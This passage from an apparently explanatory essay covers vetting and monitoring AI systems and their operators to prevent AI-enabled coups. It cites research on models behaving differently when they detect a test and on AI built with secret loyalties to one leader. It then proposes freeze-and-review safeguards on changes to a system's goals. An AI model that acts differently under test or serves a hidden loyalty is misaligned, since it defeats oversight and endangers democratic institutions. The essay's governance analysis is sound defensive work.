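Some researchers would vet the AI systems too. Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model with access to government secrets can do the same kinds of damage as a human insider. They propose testing models before granting access, monitoring them continuously, and setting out in advance what would disqualify them. Martin and Mercer think that integrity, competence and consistency are fairly good standards for judging AI as well as people, but that good intentions are harder to define for a machine. Officials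 could test a model thousands of times, which they could never do with a person, but any flaw they missed would be present in every copy. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Human operators would still decide whether to act on a model's output, so they would still need vetting.

### Who would be left to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for many people to cooperate. Plotters have always needed soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse. If AI did most of that work, a leader could need only the obedience of the AI systems and very few people. The paper warns about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties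 built in, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

No state has yet handed most of this work to AI. But Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that AI already helps the US military identify and prioritize targets in live operations, so the question is partly about the present.

Training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup would work only until somebody retrained them, so the protection would still depend on the operators. A leader who understood this would have a strong reason to choose operators for personal loyalty and call this security vetting.

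Suppose a leader orders an illegal change, and each operator who learns of it decides independently whether to refuse or report it. The chance that nobody does depends on how many people see the order and how the agency chose them:

| Share of operators who would refuse or report | Only 2 operators see the order | All 20 operators see it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 1% |
| 2%, after screening for loyalty | 96% | 67% |

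Letting more people see the order helps enormously with ordinary operators but much less with loyalists. The figures for 20 people are probably too low, since people who work together influence one another, as they did at Malmstrom. To protect against an illegal order, an agency would still need both to let many people see the order and to avoid choosing operators for their devotion to the leader.

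Defenders of vetting can reply that the leader does not have to control it. A law could forbid questions about how operators vote, protect anyone who reports an order or refuses one they reasonably believe is illegal, and let an outside judge review removals. An American court enforced something similar when it ruled for Captain Tilley, whom the Air Force had discharged for disclosing moral doubts.

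But Tilley won in 1989, almost eight years after his discharge, and a leader attempting a coup might need control of the system for only a few days. The executive also tends to run the vetting, with little interference from the courts in the United States or Pakistan, and an office that answers to the leader cannot be relied on to restrain the leader, regardless of its rules.

This objection is right about vetting, but an agency could have rules that work before anyone is removed. Suppose any operator could freeze a change to the system's goals until an outside body had reviewed it, and removing that operator did not lift the freeze. A leader would gain little by suspending the one person who objected. The person who keeps the logs could answer to the legislature or a court, and get their clearance from someone outside the executive.

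Operators could abuse such a power to obstruct an elected government whose policies they disliked. They should therefore be able to delay a change and report it, but not veto it. If the outside body did not act within, say, three days, the change could go ahead. Urgent repairs that did not change the system's goals would not have to wait.

These measures would make it much harder for a leader to take over the system with an edit that looked like any other. The leader would have to defy the freeze openly, and people outside the agency would have a chance to see it and respond. The measures would not stop a leader who sent armed men into the building.
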